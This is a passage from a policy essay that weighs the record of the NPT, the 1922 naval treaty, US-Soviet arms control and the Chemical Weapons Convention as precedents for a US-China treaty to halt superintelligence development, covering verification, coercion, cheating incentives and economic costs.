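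North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Inspectors had found the problem fourteen years before the test, but other governments failed to respond effectively. The Council imposed no sanctions in the three and a half years between North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty and the test, and China, the neighbour with the most economic influence, did not want North Korea to collapse.

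Those fourteen years, especially the eight in which the deal held back plutonium production, might count as a success if a treaty is judged by how long it delays a bomb. But a country is easiest to stop before it has much to threaten others with. North Korea's ability to hurt its neighbours protected it until it had the bomb, and the bomb has made it much harder to attack.

### Iran under attack

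Powerful states did use force against Iran. The IAEA's board first referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, after the discovery of secret nuclear work, and UN sanctions followed. A 2015 agreement capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual in weapons.

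The IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance" on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, with the United States joining later, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). At the time, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Counting one weapon per significant quantity of 25 kg, that is enough for roughly ten weapons after further enrichment, which matches the IAEA's estimate.

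Diplomacy after the bombing soon failed. In September 2025 Iran agreed in Cairo to let inspections resume, but European governments restored the UN sanctions later that month and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement, PBS reported. *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* (Davenport, 2025) describes Washington and Tehran as both supporting negotiations but unwilling to take the first step. The head of the IAEA (2025) said inspectors did return to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn.

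A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire in April, a memorandum in June and talks at the UN in September did not settle the conflict. On 1 December, Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026) reported that mediators were still trying to restart talks. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was contesting passage through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

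The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council again in September 2026, fifteen months after finding it non-compliant and after two rounds of bombing. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against, according to *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) by FDD, a think tank that favours pressure on Tehran. FDD does not expect China or Russia, which both have vetoes in the Security Council, to support new penalties.

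The referral does show that a treaty can add other countries' support to the power of a few large states. France, Germany, Britain and the United States proposed it, and the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) names thirteen co-sponsors. At least six of them (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan and Romania) had once considered building a bomb or secretly made material that could be used in one. Countries that gave up that option have reason to insist that others do the same.

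Bombing has left the inspectors knowing less than before. By November 2026 the only Iranian facility they had visited that year since the war began was the power station at Bushehr, and the agency could no longer confirm that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it did not know where the uranium was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The same article mentions an American reward of $20 million for information about the Iranian programme.

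The strikes may still have delayed a bomb. Grossi told the Security Council in October that since June 2025 the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire* (2026). But Iran would not need those buildings if it could enrich a hidden stockpile elsewhere, and nobody outside Iran can rule that out without inspections. Iran's deputy foreign minister has refused access to the damaged sites until the war is over for good. He suggested that the agency wanted to inspect them to learn how well American weapons had worked.

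His suspicion may be unfair to the IAEA, but it points to a problem for any treaty that requires declarations and allows force. MIRI's draft would require governments to tell one another where their large chip clusters are, and its earlier version would allow strikes on data centres as a last resort. Even a government that expected to comply might hesitate to give its rivals locations they could later attack.

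Iran was still a member of the NPT in November 2026. Its foreign minister said again on 1 November that Iran was keeping its commitments, but support for leaving had spread well beyond a few members of parliament, according to Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to study withdrawal and revise the country's defence doctrine (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026)). Kommersant (2026) reported that Russia, which had voted against the referral, does not want Iran to leave.

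If Iran left the NPT and built a bomb, that alone would not show what the treaty had contributed, because Iran was also weighing sanctions and the danger of attack during much of its membership. Critics would count the bomb as another failure of the treaty, and defenders could answer that Iran had spent more than half a century as a member without building one.

### A treaty under strain

The dispute over Iran was also the main reason the 2026 review conference failed. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes four weeks of talks in New York over a draft that shrank from 13 pages to eight. Under paragraph 15 of the draft, Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded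 facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text forward for adoption.

Iran had already promised in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons. A promise "never" to acquire them would have gone further, because Article X lets a member leave the treaty, after which it is free to build them. North Korea used this gap, and the members have not closed it.

Negotiators could not agree to mention North Korea and dropped a paragraph on its nuclear programme, apparently because Russia objected. When Viet then asked for agreement on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text.

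Members will hold another review in 2031. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judges that governments still strongly support the treaty in words but have done little to carry it out. Three reviews in a row have failed, which suggests that the great powers no longer treat non-proliferation as a shared interest that outweighs their quarrels. This does not prove that members are about to build bombs, since most have no wish to.

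American guarantees are weakening at the same time. South Koreans' support for having their own nuclear weapons has reached 75 to 80 per cent in some polls, according to Foreign Affairs, and some Japanese politicians want a more open debate about nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses doubts about these guarantees to argue that American power limited the spread of nuclear weapons far more than the NPT did, and that a similar treaty would not restrain AI. The article's account of why American allies held back from building nuclear weapons fits Miller's evidence.

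The next decade may show whether the treaty or American security guarantees did more to restrain South Korea and Japan. If the two countries lose confidence in American protection and still do not build nuclear weapons, the treaty and the norm behind it must have more independent strength than critics believe. If they do build them, the guarantees were probably the main restraint. A single case would not settle the question, but it would help separate the effects of two causes that have operated together for fifty years.

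### Who could coerce the United States or China?

On the evidence so far, pressure from stronger states explains many of the hardest cases of nuclear restraint, and the treaty made that pressure easier to apply. Most of the other countries that went without the bomb never wanted it. The treaty probably also had an effect of its own, but nobody has measured it well.

This helps an AI treaty only after its most difficult stage, which is getting the United States and China to agree to stop. Once they had agreed, they could put great pressure on everyone else. Most countries depend on one or the other for chips, cloud services or trade, and few could start a large AI project that both opposed. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases would then be useful precedents. They would be less useful if the United States and China fell out again, since each might protect its friends from punishment, as China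 and Russia have tried to protect Iran.

Neither the United States nor China depends on a stronger country the way South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States. Each can hurt the other's economy, the United States by restricting advanced chips and China by withholding rare earths that American industry needs. But Miller's evidence suggests that economic pressure works best on dependent countries that have not yet started a nuclear weapons program, and both the United States and China already have well-established AI industries. Force would be far more dangerous than it was against Iraq or Syria, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Even Iran, which has none, has been able to disrupt the world's oil supply in response to attack.

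Some strategists think that the two could restrain each other anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state racing for superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction. It would need no treaty, but each side would have to find the other's project in time, be willing to risk a war over it, and know whether the sabotage had worked. After two bombing campaigns in Iran, inspectors cannot account for a stockpile of uranium, and a trained model could be harder to track because it can be copied.

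If nobody can force the two leading powers to comply, a treaty between them would have to work by reassurance. Whether it could depends on what each government would do if it were sure that the other had stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | The rival stops | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 10 | 0 |
| It builds | 6 | 3 |

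It rates building alone at only 6 because it fears losing control of what it builds. If the probability that the rival really stops is r, stopping is worth 10r and building is worth 6r + 3(1 − r), so this government should stop if r is above three-sevenths, or about 43 per cent. Good verification could raise its confidence that far, and nobody would have to punish the government to make it stop.

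The 6 becomes 12 for a government that expects to control a superintelligence and dominate its rival. Building is then the better choice, even if the government is certain that its rival has stopped. Only the threat of punishment could make it comply with a treaty, and no government has ever been able to make a superpower give up a weapon it was determined to have.

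## Who is bound and what they must give up

Many critics think the NPT lasted because it never required a superpower to give up a weapon. They describe it as a cartel in which five countries that already had the bomb agreed to stop others from getting it, and all five gained from having fewer nuclear-armed rivals. A treaty against superintelligence, by contrast, would first have to bind those leading AI development.

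The charge has some support, since all five still have arsenals more than half a century after Article VI committed them to negotiate disarmament. Their defenders answer that neither superpower could disarm unless it was nearly certain the other had too, and nobody could provide that certainty during the Cold War. That may excuse them, but the United States and China would need the same certainty about each other's AI.

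The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) modelled the treaty as both a cartel and a bargain. In their theory, some countries comply only if the superpowers collude to coerce them, but this is feasible only if most others comply willingly in return for the treaty's benefits. They tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a discussion published by ISSF, thinks Coe and Vaynman miss part of the reason the superpowers colluded, which was that the two had become equally strong and equally vulnerable.

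The United States and China could collude against third countries in the same way, though rivalry might weaken their cartel. According to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, nuclear suppliers find it harder to cooperate when great powers compete more intensely. A cartel also does not restrain its own members. An AI treaty would have to include the United States and China, which have the most to give up, whereas the NPT could survive without India, Israel and Pakistan.

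### The battleship holiday

Some agreements have bound the strongest states. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. Britain had the largest navy, but the United States could afford to overtake it. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its fleet. The treaty that followed in February 1922 set these limits:

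| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio for battleships was 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with France and Italy at about 1.7 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The five also agreed not to start building any battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and in 1930 Britain, Japan and the United States extended this "holiday" to the end of 1936.

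Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers reading Tokyo's telegrams learned that it would settle for 60. Japan accepted the lower figure, and in return the three Pacific powers agreed not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific. This left the larger American and British fleets without strong bases near Japan, so Japan kept an advantage in its own waters.

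The five countries largely kept to the limits on battleships, without inspectors, because battleships are hard to build in secret. But they shifted their efforts to other ships. The treaty allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so all five built cruisers at or near that size, and Italy and Japan built some heavier than they declared. The treaty also let countries turn some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Japan did this with the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

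A cap on the largest training runs would similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms, longer reasoning by existing models and large groups of agents working together. Admirals in 1922 mostly thought of carriers as support for battleships, so they did not expect carriers, which were less restricted, to become more important. The drafters of an AI treaty could also underestimate the methods they restrict less.

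The naval treaty is also weak evidence about what would follow an AI pause. Some people see it as evidence that progress held back during a pause comes all at once when the pause ends. American shipyards did build carriers extremely fast after 1941, but mainly because the country was at war.

The treaty collapsed because Japan's leaders no longer accepted the lower ratio. They gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and in 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Fourteen years of restraint is still a respectable record for a treaty that bound the world's leading navies. Nobody expected to win a war by secretly building one extra battleship, and the limits saved all of them money.

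### What Washington and Moscow gave up

The longest series of limits on the two strongest states began in 1972:

| Agreement | What each side gave up | What it left free | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Additional launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads on each missile; bombers | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences | Missiles for attack | United States withdrew in 2002 |
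| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers and bombers above an equal ceiling | Many more warheads | Never ratified; United States exceeded it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991 | Warheads above 6,000, under its counting rules | Stored warheads; short-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
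| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads above 1,550 and deployed launchers above 700 | Stored warheads; short-range weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I had much the same loophole as the naval treaty. It froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries then put more warheads on their missiles, and by 1990 each had more than 10,000 on its long-range forces.

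The later treaties required more. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Quincy Institute describes New START as the last agreement between the two largest nuclear powers. Its ceiling of 1,550 warheads was roughly 85 per cent below the level of 1990, though the counting rules had changed. These cuts show that treaties can bind the leading powers. But 1,550 warheads can still destroy a country, so each side gave up surplus weapons and kept its ability to retaliate.

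New START began to fail before it expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia would not let them resume. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but both governments said they would still observe the numerical limits. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START*, published shortly before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, notes that Russia later offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year after the treaty ended. In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2026) gave Washington a reason to be wary, counting at least nine arms control agreements that Russia had violated under Vladimir Putin.

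No treaty has limited the size of either arsenal since then. Satellite images still show how many silos, submarines and bombers each side has, but not how many warheads a missile carries, which New START's inspectors could check. So other countries cannot confirm whether either side has stayed below 1,550. Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin signed a declaration in Shenzhen in November 2026 that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The conservative newsletter writer amuse praises the declaration in *China Will Soon Have 1,000 Nuclear Missiles*, but says it set no limits and created no inspections.

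The end of a treaty does not always lead to an arms build-up. The United States and the Soviet Union went on observing SALT I after it expired and kept roughly to SALT II for years without ratifying it. CSIS likewise expected that the end of New START would not automatically start an arms race. Such informal restraint is possible when neither side would gain much by quickly exceeding the limits.

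### Sorting chemicals by their uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention went further than any of these treaties because it allows no member to keep chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks. It also regulates a huge private industry. To do this, it sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules:

| Schedule | What it covers | Example | Main rule |
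|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with almost no use except as weapons | Sarin | A country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Firms report what they make and use; inspectors visit the larger plants |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and in the First World War | Plants that make over 30 tonnes a year report; inspectors visit some that make over 200 |

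Inspectors use the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules to decide where to look, but the ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a weapon, listed or not. An AI treaty could also sort by risk, as MIRI's draft does with separate thresholds for reporting and prohibition. A ban based on intent would be less useful for AI, because a company could build a dangerous superintelligence while trying to cure diseases.

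American chemical firms supported ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries outside it. The firms could continue to make nearly all their products, and inspectors had to protect the firms' trade secrets. The US government was more guarded about its own sites. The 1998 law that put the convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If China passed a similar law about its data centres, American officials would probably say it allowed China to cheat.

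Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline, which completed the destruction of all eight countries' declared stocks. This is the best example of rival great powers giving up an entire class of weapon under inspection.

Countries still breached the Chemical Weapons Convention after joining it. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. International investigators found that Syrian forces later used sarin and chlorine, and the other members suspended some of Syria's rights. In 2018, months after Russia had finished destroying its declared weapons, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied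 responsibility. The United States has since accused Russian troops of using a choking agent in Ukraine.

MIRI's draft copies the convention's right to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, but no member used that right in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass the accuser, or that the accused would demand one in return. Under an AI treaty, such hesitation might give a secret project the months it needed.

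The convention survived these breaches because they did not change the balance of power. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had little military use for gas, and both had nuclear weapons to deter anyone from using it against them.

### Zero versus few

Critics think a treaty that allows nobody to have a weapon is much harder to keep than one that allows everybody some. Suppose two countries agree to keep 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one secretly builds 800 more. It gains little, because even if a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of the other's arsenal, the victim would have 100 warheads left, enough to ruin the attacker. Now suppose they have agreed on zero and one secretly builds the same 800. The other has nothing to retaliate with, so the cheat may be able to dominate it.

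This helps explain why American and Russian negotiators set fairly high ceilings on their nuclear arsenals and have not agreed to eliminate them. It also explains why a total ban worked better for chemical weapons, since a country that cheats with sarin cannot dominate a nuclear power. How low a treaty can set its limit depends on whether the other parties could still punish a country after it cheated successfully.

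Supporters of nuclear disarmament answer that countries could keep the knowledge and factories to rebuild their weapons, so the advantage from cheating would not last. An AI treaty would leave its members in a similar position, with chips in monitored buildings and engineers who remember how to train models. If one government began a forbidden training run, others could threaten to start their own. But the threat works only if they find out early enough to catch up, and carrying it out would restart the race that the treaty was meant to end.

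One reply is that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike the 800 warheads, would not be worth having, because it would kill its maker too, as Aaron Scher argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* But this deters only a leader who believes it, and leaders change. Suppose each new leader has a 10 per cent chance of deciding that superintelligence can be controlled and that trying is worth the gamble. If the United States and China each had five leaders over the life of a treaty, and each leader judged independently, the chance that at least one of the ten would decide to gamble would be about 65 per cent.

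The treaty's success might make this worse. As researchers used the halt to learn how to control superintelligence, the fear that keeps governments from cheating would fade, and a government might secretly conclude that its researchers had done enough. The temptation would then be greatest near the end of the halt, when the methods look promising but nobody has tested them on a real superintelligence.

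The US and Chinese governments talk about AI mainly as something to win. War on the Rocks quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, also assume that AI could greatly increase a state's power. The Chinese account of the September summit did say that AI must stay under human control, but a leader can say this and still expect to be the one who controls it.

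### A ban on weapons and a limit on products

Nobody sells sarin or hydrogen bombs on an open market, so banning them costs an economy almost nothing. A few weapons plants and laboratories lose work, but the government was their only customer. Companies sell AI to hospitals, banks and software firms, and a model that writes customers' code is also a step towards a more capable one. A limit on AI would therefore face domestic opposition that weapons treaties never did, including from investors, employees and businesses that use AI. Mahmood reports that Chinese AI shares fell by 40 per cent between June and early November 2026, a loss of more than $480 billion. A treaty that ruled out the most profitable future products could cause similar losses in both countries.

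Limiting only the largest training runs would cost less than giving up AI altogether, because people could keep using existing models. The saving depends on how useful those models are compared with the ones the limit would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that existing models would raise a country's output by 5 per cent once businesses had learned to use them, and that better models would add another 1 per cent a year. After ten years, giving up AI altogether would leave output about 16 percentage points lower, while the limit would leave it about 11 points lower. Allowing existing models would therefore save less than a third of the cost.

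Many useful systems need far less training than a treaty would forbid. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took well under a hundredth of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that MIRI proposes. Medical and scientific tools of that size could continue under most versions of a treaty, but the large general-purpose models that earn most of the money could not improve in the usual way, through larger training runs. A limit set above the largest present runs would cost business almost nothing at first, but it would let companies get closer to whatever point is dangerous. If existing models turned out to be dangerous, the treaty would have to restrict products that people already rely on.

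AI companies might lose less than their share prices suggest. Mahmood also reports that a leaked filing showed an $8 billion operating loss at Anthropic in 2025. Developers spend heavily on training partly because their competitors do, as navies once did on battleships, and a limit that bound all of them would let each spend less. Companies that hope to win the race would still object, as would investors who had paid for the chance of winning.

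Private ownership makes the politics harder, but governments can still compel companies to act. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company had to disable them for everyone, according to Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Amir counts this against the idea of a pause, because Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue. The episode also shows that a government can stop a leading developer, although the US had no agreement with other governments that would have stopped the developer's rivals too.

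Amir thinks governments should settle for restraints that each would want whatever its rivals did, such as a crisis hotline and a rule that a person must authorise any use of lethal force. These would cost the economy little. He may be too optimistic that governments would keep to them without outside enforcement. A commander could lose a battle by waiting for human approval while the enemy's machines fire at once, and would then have a reason to stop waiting.

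### Equals, or a winner and a loser

Some specialists think the main obstacle to a treaty is that the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He defends the rule, which Mahmood also cites, that rivals limit strategic arms only as equals or after one decides it cannot win. He says SALT I fits because the Soviet lead in missiles offset the American lead in warheads, and the INF Treaty fits because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided by 1987 that his country could not afford the arms race. China still hopes to overtake the United States in AI, so McGuire would first use American policy to persuade Beijing that it cannot.

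This is a fair reading of the treaties from 1972 onwards, but it rests on a handful of agreements between the same two countries. They were roughly equal for most of the period they were negotiating, so most of their treaties would have been between equals even if equality made no difference. The 1963 test ban fits less well, because the United States then had six or seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. McGuire answers that both countries had already done many tests and that the treaty set identical limits for both. That suggests the two sides need a rule that burdens them about equally, which they may be able to find without being equally strong.

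McGuire's rule leaves out the naval treaty because it had five parties, but the treaty poses more of a problem for his claim that no leader has given up its advantage. Britain had been the leading naval power for more than a century, yet in 1922 it accepted equality with the United States because it expected to lose an expensive race. A leader may therefore agree to parity if it thinks its lead will not last.

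Building a lead to bargain with also takes time. NATO decided in December 1979 to put new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in 1983, when the missiles arrived, and signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. The strategy worked, but it took eight years, including some of the most dangerous of the Cold War. Many people who want an AI treaty think it is needed sooner than that.

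Pressure might also fail. Amir points out that within a year of Washington restricting sales of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. That supports the view that China will respond to controls by building its own industry. But Mahmood puts China's production of AI computing power at only about 4 per cent of the American level, which suggests that the controls still constrain China.

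People in Beijing also remember how the Soviet Union ended. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation with a counterpart there. Told that the superpowers had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An opinion article in China's Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, supports learning from Cold War arms control but warns that talk of it could also be a way to lock in China's disadvantage in international rules.

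China already behaves this way about nuclear weapons, where it is also behind. CISAC's *What comes after New START?* recounts that in 2020 an American negotiator put Chinese flags on a table in Vienna to shame Beijing for staying away from talks with Russia, and that China called this "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing". China still refuses to negotiate cuts with the two larger nuclear powers, arguing that its force, which outside estimates put at about 620 warheads, is far smaller than theirs. Gottemoeller (2025), who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that new talks would be worthwhile if they controlled China's "rush to parity", and that this could be done. If talks achieved this, it would be the first clear case of China accepting a limit on its arsenal while behind, and would weaken McGuire's argument about AI.

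Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's progress to obtain limits that bind both countries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to treating the current US-China talks as an arms control negotiation, since they could reduce some risks without any agreed limit on AI models.

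A treaty could also create parity if both countries agreed that nobody would go beyond today's best American models. Chinese companies could then catch up, which McGuire estimates would take six months to a year. Beijing would find that easier to accept than a freeze with each side where it stands. The United States would give up a lead of less than a year and the chance to extend it. American leaders who expect China to catch up anyway would lose little by agreeing, as Britain did in 1922, but those who expect to pull further ahead would see it as conceding the race.
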